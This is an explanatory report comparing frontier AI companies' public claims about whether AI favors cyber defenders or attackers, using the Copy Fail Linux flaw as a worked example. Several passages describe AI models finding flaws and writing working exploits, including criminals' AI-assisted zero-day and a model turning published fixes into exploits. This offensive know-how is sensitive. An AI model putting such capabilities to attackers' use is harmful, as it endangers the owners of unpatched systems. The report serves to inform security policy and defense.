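# What frontier AI companies say about whether AI favors cyber defenders

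## What it would mean for AI to favor defenders

Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, sell technology that can help people find weaknesses in software, whether they want to protect computer systems or break into them. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI and several other developers have said publicly which side they expect to gain more, and most expect it to be defenders in the end. They differ on how dangerous the period before then will be, what defenders' gain depends on, and who should get the strongest models.

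Scholars treat this as a question about the "offense-defense balance", a term from military studies. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organizations that lag in security, defines the balance as how much each side must invest, relative to the other, to win. On land, the rule of thumb is that an invader needs three soldiers for every defender. In computing, the common belief is that attackers have the advantage. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments from the literature that defense has the advantage and nine that offense does. He doubts that a single balance exists, since people variously measure it in money, damage, the temptation to attack, or inconvenience. He thinks it is more useful to ask whether AI shifts the current situation toward offense or defense. AI could shift it toward defense and still leave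 attackers ahead, if they started far enough ahead.

### The life of a flaw

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that helps coordinate repairs, describes the usual steps for handling one in its guide *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. Someone discovers the flaw and reports it to the software's maker. The maker checks the report, ranks it against all the others, and prepares a fix. The public learns of the flaw and the fix, and then the people who run the software install the fix, a step CERT/CC assigns to them alone.

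A recent flaw called Copy Fail is an example of this. In 2017 the developers of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, changed some encryption code to make it faster. The change accidentally let anyone with an ordinary account on a machine alter the copy of a file in the machine's memory, even if they only had permission to read that file. By altering a program that runs with administrator rights, they could take over the machine. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nine-Year-Old Zero-Day Flaw in Linux Kernel*, Taeyang Lee of the security firm Theori found the flaw nine years later with an AI tool that analyzes source code, and reported it on March 23, 2026.

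According to Tenable, a security company, in *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)*, the fix entered the main version of Linux on April 1, and the public disclosure came on April 29. With the disclosure, Theori released an exploit, meaning working code or a procedure that turns a vulnerability into an attack. Theori released it so that defenders could test their own machines, but anyone could run it. On May 1, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency added Copy Fail to its list of flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Hundreds more exploits appeared within five days of the disclosure. A researcher quoted in CyberScoop's *‘Copy Fail’ is a real Linux security crisis wrapped in AI slop* judged that most were AI-made copies that changed little more than the colors or the programming language.

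Sources conflict on whether ordinary users had a fix by then. Most people get Linux from a distributor such as Ubuntu or Red Hat, which packages its own version. CyberScoop reports that the major distributors had issued patches before the disclosure. But Tenable's list for April 30, the day after the disclosure, shows only Arch Linux as patched, with Ubuntu, SUSE and Red Hat still working on fixes and Debian and Amazon Linux vulnerable. Tenable's list seems more reliable because it is dated and gives each distributor's status. Even when a patch is available, a machine isn't protected until its owner installs it and, for this flaw, restarts the machine. The patch gap is the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and the installation of its fix on the systems that need it. For a Debian server, the gap was at least 38 days and still growing when Tenable drew up its list.

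Attacks can also come before the patch. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's makers, so no fix exists yet. The US standards agency's glossary entry, NIST's *zero day attack*, also defines the term by the flaw being previously unknown. Google's threat researchers use a narrower definition. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) include only flaws that attackers exploited before a public patch came out. They counted 90 in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. In one case, criminals were exploiting a flaw in Oracle's business software by August 9, 2025, weeks before any patch, and executives at many organizations later received extortion emails about stolen data. Copy Fail was a zero-day in the broad sense until Lee reported it, but none of the accounts above describes an attack before the patch, which it would need to meet Google's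 definition.

### Where AI can help each side

AI can enter at every one of these steps, and it does not help both sides equally at each.

AI may write safer code than people do, but it may also repeat one weakness across thousands of programs, and it certainly produces more software that needs defending. Lohn expects both the benefit and the drawbacks.

The companies discuss finding flaws more than any other step. A bug-finding agent is an AI system that searches code for vulnerabilities on its own and often proposes fixes. An attacker can run one on open-source software such as Linux as easily as a defender can, without touching anyone's machine. But Lohn points out that a company can scan a gigabyte of its own private code at leisure, whereas an intruder would have to analyze it on the victim's computers or copy it out, and either could expose the intruder.

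After a flaw is discovered, AI's help is less evenly split between attackers and defenders. AI can produce vulnerability reports faster than people can check them. Researchers complained to CyberScoop that Theori's AI-written announcement was alarmist and gave little technical detail, so security teams had to do extra checking even though the flaw was real. AI can also draft patches, but once a flaw is public, it can help attackers write exploits too. Charrier and colleagues already see the time between disclosure and widespread exploitation shrinking.

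Defenders have to install patches, a burden that attackers mostly do not share. A hospital cannot restart its systems whenever a patch arrives, and a bad patch can do as much harm as an attack. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded airlines. Defenders also need tools that work reliably, while an attacker may be content with one that fails nine times in ten. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that there is no standard way to assure the quality of AI security tools, which slows their adoption in critical sectors but does not slow attackers. Lohn is more hopeful, arguing that defenders have more room to improve because they often patch far too slowly, while attackers are already fast.

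### The defender's dilemma and the intruder's

Much of the argument starts from the defender's dilemma, an old saying that an attacker needs to succeed only once while a defender must succeed every time. Google's *Secure, Empower, Advance* (2024) takes the dilemma as its theme, though it also calls such phrases over-simplified.

Lohn's thought experiment shows both the force of the saying and its weak point. In it, a defender's AI finds and closes a million possible ways in, while an attacker's inferior AI finds only a thousand. If the defender missed even one of that thousand, the attacker can get in. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the defender has closed 99.9 percent of all the ways in and the attacker tries 1,000 of them at random. The chance that at least one is open is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. If the defender has closed only 99 percent, the attacker is almost certain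 to get in.

But that result depends entirely on the assumption that the flaws are "drawn at random". Lohn's other version supposes that the better AI finds everything the worse one finds, plus other flaws. The defender then closes all thousand, and the attacker gets nothing. So much depends on how often different AI systems find the same flaws when searching the same code. The trade publication IT Brief New Zealand argues that AI makes it more likely that two parties will independently discover the same flaw. This would help defenders who search early, but it would also push an attacker who holds a secret flaw to use it before someone else reports it.

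The usual objection to the dilemma is that getting in is only the first step of an attack. Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, reversed the dilemma: inside a network, the intruder must hide every trace because the defender can start responding after noticing just one. Lohn lists the same idea among the advantages of defense. An intruder may have to get a message past the firewall, install software without alerting the antivirus program, and then move data without looking unusual. If an attack takes ten steps and each has a 90 percent chance of going unnoticed, the whole attack goes unnoticed only about 35 percent of the time. Copy Fail is an example of one such step, since an attacker can use it only with some existing access to the machine.

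The objection has limits too. Bejtlich himself says that detection depends on how much of the network defenders can see, which they often don't control. Copy Fail changes a file only in memory, so a standard examination of the disk would find nothing. Some flaws let an attacker take the data in one step, leaving nothing further to detect. Attackers can also try again. An intruder with a 35 percent chance per attempt has about a 72 percent chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, if the defenders learn nothing from the failures. They often do learn something, because a failed attack can expose the attacker's methods and equipment.

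Each saying is right about a different part of an attack. AI that speeds up the search for flaws mostly strengthens the dilemma, at least until the fixes are in place. AI that watches a network around the clock strengthens the objection, particularly for small organizations that could never pay people to do it. Being able to repeat attacks easily helps attackers even where defense improves. Lohn notes that if AI multiplies the number of attacks, defenders must stop a larger share of them to keep the number of break-ins from rising.

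### Four claims that sound alike

The claim that AI gives defenders the advantage can mean at least four things.

| Claim | The sentence written out | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Defenders with today's AI are ahead of attackers with today's AI. | Attackers winning more than they lose now |
| Long-run | Once both sides have adapted to AI, defenders will be ahead. | Very little that happens this year |
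| Conditional | Defenders will be ahead if they get strong models early and patch quickly. | Defenders doing all that and still falling behind |
| Usefulness | AI helps defenders do their work. | Tools that waste defenders' time; attackers' gains are irrelevant |

The usefulness claim is the easiest to prove but the least informative. A tool that halves the time needed to investigate an alarm is useful to defenders even if attackers have gained twice as much from AI. The long-run claim is much more informative, but there is hardly any way to test it yet. The conditional claim is often the most honest, but if defenders lose, its supporters can always say that the defenders did not do enough. It can be tested only if its author states the conditions precisely enough for others to check whether they were met.

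Writers outside the companies tend to keep these claims separate. In a 2025 report for the Washington think tank CNAS, Caleb Withers found that AI had historically benefited defenders and warned that future models could shift the advantage to attackers. The subtitle of the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, "Short-term Offensive Opportunities, Long-term Defensive Advantage", puts the defenders' advantage later than the attackers'. CSET, Lohn's research center, gives no single answer in its summary of his *Anticipating AI’s Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, but makes the conditional claim that defenders could tilt the odds by taking certain actions.

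"Defenders" include both a bank with hundreds of security staff and an accounting firm with none. AI could easily give one of them an advantage over attackers while leaving the other at a disadvantage.

### What the companies publish, and what can test it

How much a statement commits its author depends a good deal on where it appears. Product launches are meant to sell something and usually need only the usefulness claim. Policy papers argue for laws or funding that the company wants. They make the broadest predictions and seldom specify when to check them. Testimony to a legislature puts a named person on record, and knowingly false statements of fact can bring legal penalties, though a forecast that turns out wrong doesn't count as one. Research posts commit their authors to particular methods and numbers. So do system cards, which describe a new model's tests and safeguards, and outsiders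 with access to the model can try to repeat some of those tests.

Threat reports make claims about actual events. Many are misuse reports, in which a company describes how attackers used its AI models, or AI in general. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), for example, draws on investigations of break-ins, activity seen in Google's Gemini models, and the group's other research. It describes a zero-day exploit that the group believes criminals developed with AI, and says that Google's discovery "may have prevented its use". Such hedges make the report more credible and show how much of it rests on inference.

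The companies offer several kinds of evidence for their claims, some of which measure only attackers or only defenders instead of comparing the two. Arguments can compare the two sides, but they don't provide measurements. A controlled test in which a model tries to break into a practice network measures offense, and it compares the two sides only if something is defending the network. A count of the flaws found by a bug-finding agent measures what defenders discovered, but not how many machines received the fix or what attackers found with similar tools.

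Misuse reports have the reverse gap, since they cover attackers, and only those who were caught. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that a rise in reported attacks could come from better detection rather than more attacks. Incidents in which a company's own model broke into a real system, or found a previously unknown weakness, show what a model can do against one target, but not how often a better-prepared defender would have stopped it. Companies' decisions about who may use their strongest models are good evidence of what they believe, because those decisions lose them money and customers, but the companies could still be wrong about which side is ahead.

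## What Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta say

### Google's forecast of 2024

Google made its boldest prediction in February 2024. *Secure, Empower, Advance*, its paper on the defender's dilemma, called AI "the best opportunity to upend" the dilemma and give defenders "a decisive advantage over attackers". By then Google had seen little use of AI in break-ins, mostly to trick people, so the prediction was largely about tools that neither side had yet.

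Google gives several reasons why attackers have the advantage. Software grows more complex every year, and the people who designed the internet's basic protocols did not make security a core requirement. Most organizations with something to steal have no IT staff, and the experts at larger companies get more alerts than they can handle. An attacker who finds a flaw can keep it secret for years. Google expected AI to read code and network records on a scale no human team can manage, and to give every small firm something like a competent security expert.

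The case that defenders will gain *more* than attackers rests mostly on small firms. Google argued that every attacker already has some skill while many organizations have none, so a technology that helps beginners most should help defenders most. It cited early studies in which inexperienced workers gained more from AI than skilled ones. But this argument considers only current attackers. AI could also turn people who now lack the skill into attackers, and Google itself expected AI to strengthen "threat actors with limited resources and capabilities".

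The paper's figures show that AI is useful to defenders, but they do not measure what attackers would gain. Analysts on Google's incident response teams saved 51 percent of their time by using generative AI. Google's Gemini model fixed 15 percent of the bugs that one set of automated testing tools had found, which came to hundreds of patches. VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, reported that AI detected malicious scripts up to 70 percent better than traditional methods alone.

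Google warned that without "careful intervention and close cooperation", AI could bring another arms race and carry the defender's dilemma far into the future. It wanted AI security tools to be secure themselves, because software with deep access to a network is an attractive target. It wanted researchers, who tended to publish new attacks, to put more work into defenses. It wanted governments to let developers train on public data, to release their own security data, to buy AI tools faster, and to avoid restricting those tools in critical infrastructure or letting users opt out of them. Google trains models on public data and sells cloud services to governments, so it would want several of these policies even if it had no view on the dilemma.

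Google's argument depends mostly on its conditions about data and access. In 2024, Google thought defenders had a "(tenuous)" advantage because one security company can learn from hundreds or thousands of customers' networks, and few attackers have anything comparable. It called this advantage fragile, since attackers can steal models or tamper with them. An appendix describes the future Google hopes for, in which attackers have worse AI than defenders and limited computing power, and sanctions keep hostile states from the most advanced technology. Defenders would be likely to do better under those conditions, so the forecast depends more on who has the best AI than on what AI can do.

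In March 2024, Phil Venables, then Google Cloud's chief information security officer, told the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive that generative AI would give defenders a significant advantage within three to five years (2027 to 2029). He expected at least a tenfold improvement in defenders' capability and productivity. He reasoned that a defender can tune a model on the organization's own data, while an attacker "has to be generic across everything". He added that an attacker who already had that data would have no need to attack.

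Venables also said attackers were making so little use of AI because their old methods still worked. If he was right, their slow adoption was not evidence that AI was poorly suited to attacks.

The same article quotes a doubter, Kelly Shortridge of the cloud company Fastly, who had called generative AI "a solution in search of a problem". That remark is now out of date. Her view that defenders could take back the advantage with modern software engineering, with or without AI, has held up better.

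### What Google added in 2026

In May 2026, Google's policy page *How AI Can Reverse the Defender's Dilemma* still used the 2024 paper's subtitle as its heading and still called this "our once-in-a-generation moment" to change cyberspace for the better.

Google was less optimistic before Congress the next month. In testimony to a House subcommittee on June 4, Sandra Joyce, who leads the company's threat intelligence group, warned that attackers "may have the initiative in the short term" and could break in through large numbers of newly found flaws, even as defenders use AI to harden their software (Joyce 2026, *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*). She also feared that AI agents, which can act without a person directing each step, would let attackers move faster than today's defenses can handle. She described a "transition period" between the arrival of strong cyber-capable models and the point at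 which defenses have adapted to them. The 2024 paper had warned that defenders could fail, but had not said that attackers might have the lead at first.

Joyce had one confirmed case, reported by Google's threat researchers, of criminals using AI to develop a zero-day exploit. She inferred from it that governments must be doing the same research, and she expected other AI-developed zero-days to be in use already. This is plausible, but it is a judgment based on her experience and a single example.

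She also said that attackers do not need a breakthrough model, because they have found vulnerabilities with weaker models by adding a harness, which is software built around a model to put it to work on a task. If she is right, keeping the best models away from attackers protects defenders less than Google's 2024 roadmap implied, since attackers could still find vulnerabilities with weaker AI than defenders have.

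Joyce said that to tilt the balance, defenders "must close the exploit window entirely". They are far from doing so, as some Linux distributors still had no fix for the Copy Fail flaw the day after its disclosure. She proposed a four-step cycle in which defenders map what an attacker could reach, scan for flaws and rank them by real danger, let AI agents write and apply the fixes, and then watch the running systems for whatever got through. These steps are also the four stages of Google AI Threat Defense, a product the company sells. She did not name a law for Congress to pass.

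Joyce said that cybersecurity would remain fiercely contested for years to come, then ended with the hope of tipping the scales "permanently in favor of the defender". She gave no date for reaching that goal.

Six weeks later, another Google executive wrote as if defenders had already reached it. In *How AI leverages deep context as the defender's advantage*, deSouza (2026), the chief operating officer of Google Cloud, who runs its security products, wrote that AI is "delivering a decisive defender's advantage". The 2024 statement also used the word "decisive", but for an opportunity, whereas deSouza describes something already happening. He gives a reason similar to Venables's, that a defender knows where everything on the network is, how each application behaves and who is responsible for it, while an intruder has to probe from outside. The size of this advantage depends on whether a given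 defender actually knows these things.

DeSouza also writes in the essay that the handoff between the first and second stages of an attack used to take eight hours and now takes 22 seconds. He describes the criminals' zero-day exploit as "built entirely with AI", but Joyce's narrower account is safer to rely on. She had said only that they used a model to help find the flaw and weaponize it.

As evidence that defenders are keeping up, deSouza cited the bank Morgan Stanley, a Google Cloud customer. He wrote that it cut its average time to detect threats by 99.9 percent, going from a 45-minute window to mitigation in 90 seconds or less. If both figures measure the same thing, they are inconsistent, because going from 45 minutes to 90 seconds is a cut of about 97 percent. Perhaps one figure is for detection and the other for the whole response, but the essay does not explain. Either way, a faster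 response at one bank is evidence that AI is useful to defenders, but it does not establish whether they are keeping up with attackers.

Joyce and deSouza could both be right if they have different defenders in mind. Joyce was worried about slow patching and exhausted security teams across American infrastructure, while deSouza's example is a global bank that has bought the tools and mapped its network. But the 2024 argument depended on accounting and construction firms with no security staff. Google's evidence that defenders now have the advantage comes from the bank, which was among the defenders that needed the least help.

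### Microsoft: opportunity without a forecast

Microsoft describes much the same technology but usually doesn't predict a winner. Microsoft's *The state of cyber defense*, on the web page for its annual threat survey, the 2025 Digital Defense Report, credits AI with cutting defenders' response times from hours to minutes and blocking billions in fraud. In a separate summary of that report, Microsoft (2026) said it had stopped $4 billion in fraud in the year to April 2025 and blocked 1.6 million attempts an hour to create fake accounts. These figures support the claim that AI is useful to defenders. A large number of blocked attempts could mean that the defense is strong, that attackers are trying more often, or both.

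In the spring of 2026, Microsoft published *AI-powered defense for an AI-accelerated threat landscape*, an undated post that promises a product preview for that June. Microsoft wrote that models could now find weaknesses on their own and chain several minor ones into a working attack. It said the same abilities could speed up defenders' work "when applied correctly", and that it hoped to "tilt the balance in favor of defenders" together with the rest of the industry. The company was then testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and reported substantial improvements over earlier models on Microsoft's own benchmark for writing rules that detect attacks. That benchmark measures one defensive skill and does not include an attacker.

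Microsoft was more specific about where defenders are weak, listing five areas in which autonomous attacks gain "disproportionate advantage": patching, open-source software, customers' own source code, systems exposed to the internet, and basic security hygiene. Customers who use its cloud software get fixes automatically. Those who run Microsoft products on their own machines must install every update themselves, which the company now calls a "fundamental requirement". The patch gap would therefore be very different for these two groups, even if they ran the same software and faced attackers with the same AI. This is a real advantage of cloud services, which Microsoft sells.

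Microsoft also warns in the post that finding flaws is only the first step, because a flood of unranked results can overwhelm the developers who have to fix them. It concludes that organizations that stay current and use AI-powered tools will be much harder to break into than those that don't. That is very likely true, but it compares defenders with other defenders, so every organization could follow the advice and still lose ground to attackers.

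Microsoft says attackers had the advantage before AI. Its post *Beyond the benchmark*, quoted in the newsletter *THE PROMPT for Microsoft Security*, says that in the race between defenders and attackers to find a flaw first, time has been on the attacker's side for as long as software has existed, because modern code is so vast and interconnected.

In July 2026 Microsoft launched Project Perception, a group of AI agents that simulate attacks on an organization, detect threats and repair weaknesses. Security teams call these roles red, blue and green, and Google also sells an agent for each. Microsoft's launch post, *Rethinking security for the age of AI*, said that the cost of offense was falling while the amount and complexity of what needs protecting kept growing. Hayete Gallot, who runs Microsoft's security business, said at the launch event that attacks had gone from AI-assisted to AI-operated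 to autonomous, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Microsoft had a product to sell and so a reason to emphasize the threat, which makes these remarks weak evidence of how far attackers have come, but they do show that Microsoft was not telling its customers that defenders had already won.

The newest statement is the *2026 Microsoft Digital Defense Report*, published on October 1 and covering July 2025 through June 2026. In its opening statement, Terrell Cox, a deputy chief information security officer, and Mike Yeh, a company lawyer, write that AI has compressed "the security cycle from days to minutes", and that the abilities that make attackers faster can also let defenders work more continuously and at machine speed (Microsoft, 2026). They describe organizations' task as "keeping pace", a much smaller ambition than Google's decisive advantage. In its list of ten takeaways from the report, Microsoft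 (2026) likewise includes both cheaper, faster attacks and faster defense. Microsoft does not forecast which side will have the advantage in either the opening statement or the list.

Coker (2026), in *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*, an article for Infosecurity Magazine, reports Microsoft as saying that attackers are getting the advantages of AI first and that defenders must adapt quickly to close the gap. *Microsoft warnt* (2026), from the German news site WinFuture, also says that attackers are currently benefiting from AI faster than defenders. Both articles paraphrase Microsoft, whose own takeaways are more even-handed. But if the articles are right, Microsoft's view of the present is the reverse of deSouza's, because it holds that attackers started ahead and are, for now, extending their lead.

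That would not make AI the main reason organizations get hacked. Coker quotes the company on how its own testers break in through accounts and permissions: "Most of what we exploit there has nothing to do with AI." These break-ins usually succeed because people and programs keep more access than they need, which is an old problem. Microsoft also wrote that attackers' use of AI had increased the speed and scale of attacks but had not produced new methods. This fits Shortridge's case for ordinary engineering, since removing unneeded access makes things harder for intruders whether or not they use AI.

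The advantage Microsoft does see for defenders is in threat data, as it is for Google. Microsoft says sharing and combining that data is one of the most powerful things under a defender's control, because some attack patterns show up only when a company looks at its email, accounts, devices and cloud services together. Microsoft processes more than 165 trillion security signals a day. Few attackers could collect that much data, but most defenders couldn't either, so they would have to get the benefit through a company like Microsoft or Google.

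### Amazon and Meta

Chris Betz, chief information security officer of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, did not share Google's optimism in March 2024. He told Cybersecurity Dive that it was too early to say whether generative AI favored defenders or attackers. This was a reasonable answer at the time, since researchers had not yet seen attackers improve their operations much with AI. Joyce's testimony describes a very different situation only two years later, so Betz's remark is a poor guide to what Amazon thinks now.

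In a July 2024 open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for releasing open-weight models. Anyone can download the parameters of such models, and the developer cannot control how people use them. He reasoned that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to hold bad actors in check. He was writing about the misuse of AI in general, and gave Meta's protection of its social networks as an example.

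In Google's 2024 roadmap, defenders do well partly because attackers have worse AI. Zuckerberg would instead let both sides have similar models and rely on defenders having more computing power. A government or a big bank has that advantage, but a small accounting firm has it only if a cloud provider or a security company uses computing power on its behalf.

### Which claims they make, and how to check them

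Sorted by the four kinds of claim, the statements look like this.

| Statement | Kind of claim | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Google, February 2024 | Conditional | Better data and AI than attackers have, friendly policy, research |
| Venables, March 2024 | Long-run | Three to five years |
| Betz, March 2024 | None; too early to say | |
| Zuckerberg, July 2024 | Conditional | Similar models for everyone, more computing power for defenders |
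| Microsoft, spring 2026 | Conditional | Correct use of AI, prompt patching |
| Joyce, June 2026 | Present, with attackers possibly ahead; long-run as a goal | Closing the exploit window |
| deSouza, July 2026 | Present, with defenders ahead | Thorough knowledge of one's own network |
| Microsoft, October 2026 | Usefulness, for both sides | |

Only Venables gave a date. He also told Cybersecurity Dive that the early signs would be security teams getting more done, monitoring more with the same people and tools, and dealing with known threats faster. He thought attacks and incidents would almost certainly fall once those signs appeared.

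That last step is the doubtful one, because all three early signs measure defenders and could appear even if attackers were improving faster. Microsoft's proposed measures are somewhat better. In its takeaways, Microsoft advises organizations to stop counting installed patches and to track how much of their exposure they have removed and how quickly they contain a threat. These measures don't include attackers' speed, but an organization could compare them with it.

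A fall in incidents would be a much stronger sign, but the figures so far do not show one. Coker reports that, among the incidents Microsoft studied, the share that began with an attack on an internet-facing application rose from 15 percent in 2025 to 24 percent in 2026. The share that began with phishing rose from 7 to 23 percent, while social engineering as a whole fell from 15 to 7 percent. Phishing is normally a kind of social engineering, so Microsoft must have classified some of these incidents unusually. Coker thinks AI likely caused part of both increases. But because these figures are percentages, they do not show whether the total number of incidents rose or fell.

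The number of known flaws is rising. In the online summary of its *2026 Digital Defense Report* (2026), Microsoft counted nearly 40,000 newly published vulnerabilities in the first half of the year and said the number was on track to roughly double in 2026. Some of the increase reflects defenders' success, because a flaw has to be found before anyone can fix it. But it also means defenders have more patches to install, and attackers can read about the published flaws too. Venables's three-year mark falls in March 2027 and his five-year mark in March 2029.

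## What Anthropic, OpenAI and the joint letter of August 2026 say

Unlike Venables, Anthropic and OpenAI do not name years by which defenders should be well ahead. The companies do forecast how soon attackers will get strong models, and they give that time in months.

### Anthropic's "inflection point"

In October 2025, Anthropic wrote in *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) that AI had reached an "inflection point" in cybersecurity, meaning that models had become useful for real security work to both attackers and defenders. As evidence, it cited a US government contest in which AI systems found previously unknown flaws in real code, and criminals and suspected spies it had caught using its Claude models. Google's 2024 paper had also presented AI as a turning point, but as a chance for defenders to escape an old disadvantage. Anthropic's post reads more like a warning. It said that defenders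 had to adopt AI to keep pace and should not "cede the cyber advantage" to attackers, but it did not predict which side would win.

The post also describes an attempt to favor defenders through training. While preparing its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model, Anthropic had a small team improve the model's ability to find and patch flaws. The team avoided improvements that clearly favor attackers, such as advanced exploitation or writing malware. A developer could help defenders through its choice of training if it could improve defensive skills without also improving offensive ones.

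In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. On April 7 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, and Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that this gap had closed. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 had produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the test with Mythos Preview, it produced 181. Anthropic had not trained it specifically to write exploits. The skill came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at patching.

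### Defenders in the long run, perhaps attackers first

Carlini and colleagues nevertheless expect AI to favor defenders once security reaches "a new equilibrium". They think most security tools have favored defenders, including fuzzers, which find bugs by feeding programs random input. They say the old equilibrium lasted about twenty years, during which attackers' techniques became more sophisticated but attacks kept the same basic shape they had in 2006. Models that find and exploit flaws at large scale could disrupt that equilibrium. In the long run, the team expects defenders to direct their resources more efficiently and use the models to fix bugs before new code ships.

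Until then, they write, the advantage will go to whichever side makes better use of the models. Attackers could have the advantage at first if the leading AI companies release such models carelessly. They add that the transition period "may be tumultuous regardless".

Their advice to defenders suggests why careful releases might not be enough. Without human help, Mythos Preview could turn the public record of a flaw and its fix into an exploit, a job that used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. Every published fix therefore helps attackers until people install it. More published flaws will also mean more attempted attacks, and most companies can't hire enough people to respond to them all.

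Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look for a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. This confirms a weakness in Google's 2024 argument about beginners, which is that AI can also give unskilled people the means to attack, at least if they have a model this strong. Few attackers could have had one in April 2026.

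The long-run forecast is hard to test because nobody has said what the new equilibrium would look like or when it should arrive. If attackers did better for five years, Anthropic could still say the transition was not over. The company made the forecast more conditional in *Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement of the program for sharing the model: "For cyber defenders to come out ahead, we need to act now." It estimated that defending the world's computer systems might take years, while AI would probably advance substantially within months. If both estimates are right, a head start of a few months covers only a small part of the work.

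### What Anthropic has said since June 2026

In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2, 2026), Anthropic forecast that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027, and could release them without safeguards against misuse. The forecast weakens the hope that Carlini and colleagues had placed in careful releases, because Anthropic controls only the release of its own models. Defenders have to use the time its restraint gives them to make repairs.

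The forecast has held up well so far. OpenAI said on September 1 that its Astra model had reached the "critical" threshold for cyber ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Astra is a comparable model, but OpenAI planned to limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first, so this was not the careless release in the forecast. The forecast also referred to "many" companies, and OpenAI is only one.

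Anthropic ended the June post by saying it hoped to enable "a permanent advantage for defenders". Joyce used nearly the same word before Congress two days later. Neither explained how to recognize a permanent advantage, or why attackers would stop adapting to it.

Anthropic also wrote in the June post that the bottleneck was now checking, disclosing and patching flaws, and that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to those later steps. In August, it wrote in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the limited release had given defenders "a window of time" before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors.

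On October 8, Anthropic (2026) announced a new program called the Cyber Mission and wrote that its Glasswing partners, who had used that window to find many vulnerabilities, "haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". A companion post, *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), reported that Anthropic's own scans had found over 29,000 candidate flaws, of which its reviewers had checked about 6,000. Anthropic was admitting that six months with one of the strongest models available had not been enough. That is harder to explain as marketing than a general statement that work remains, which a company has some reason to make when launching its next program.

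Anthropic's new program went beyond giving defenders access to its models, Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure*. It offered on-site engineers and threat research to the people who protect the computers that run power grids, water systems and transport. *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026) introduced the story with a quotation describing such systems as "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix". A better model than the attacker's is only part of what these defenders need.

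Anthropic's newest statement, issued jointly with OpenAI on December 5, applies the same reasoning to cryptography. While testing unreleased models, the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. Anthropic (2026) gave two reasons for such tests: they show what the models can do before release, and "finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act". The companies are withholding their methods but acknowledge that American labs are not the only ones doing research, so others may find the same weaknesses.

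Time matters even more here than with ordinary software flaws, because replacing cryptography usually takes years. Cryptographers designed the replacement, post-quantum cryptography, to withstand future quantum computers, and it does not share these weaknesses. In April, Carlini and colleagues praised the US standards agency for starting work on it in 2016, when quantum computers were probably more than a decade away. That early start now helps against a different danger, which supports Anthropic's case for preparing early. But the preparation took many years of public work, far longer than the head start that any AI company has offered defenders.

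### OpenAI's plans of December 2025 and April 2026

OpenAI began with the danger. In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), published that December, it said it would plan and test as though each new model could reach the "High" level of cyber ability in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if it can do either of two things:

- develop working zero-day exploits that break into well-defended systems remotely
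- give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites that aim at real-world effects

OpenAI had seen scores on capture-the-flag challenges (hacking puzzles) rise from 27 percent in August 2025 to 76 percent in November with a newer model. Both parts of the level's definition describe attacks, and the post sets no matching threshold for defense. OpenAI can therefore use the level to judge when a model has become dangerous, but not whether defenders have gained more from it than attackers.

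In the post, OpenAI said it wanted its models to give significant advantages to defenders, whom it described as "often outnumbered and under-resourced", but it did not forecast whether they would. It acknowledged that attack and defense often rely on the same knowledge, and that no system can guarantee that it will prevent all misuse without severely hurting defensive work.

By the following spring OpenAI was more hopeful. In its April 2026 action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, it was "confident that advanced AI can shift the balance toward defense rather than offense". It presented this shift only as a possibility, saying that the United States and its allies can turn their present lead in AI into a lasting advantage in defense if they move quickly and responsibly.

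OpenAI considers that lead temporary. It wrote that strong cyber-capable AI will almost certainly become available worldwide as techniques spread and open-source alternatives improve. It also wrote that attackers do not need the best models to do real harm, a point Joyce later made to Congress. If so, merely having better AI than attackers gives defenders little protection. They have to use it to make repairs while the lead lasts, and they can repair more if more of them have it.

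OpenAI uses this argument to support wide access. Three weeks after Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, OpenAI criticized the idea of limiting such systems to "a very small number of approved partners", without naming Anthropic. It preferred to expand trusted access, which means giving vetted defenders models, or model abilities, that are withheld from the general public. By June Anthropic was also saying that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The two companies disagreed mainly about how fast to widen access.

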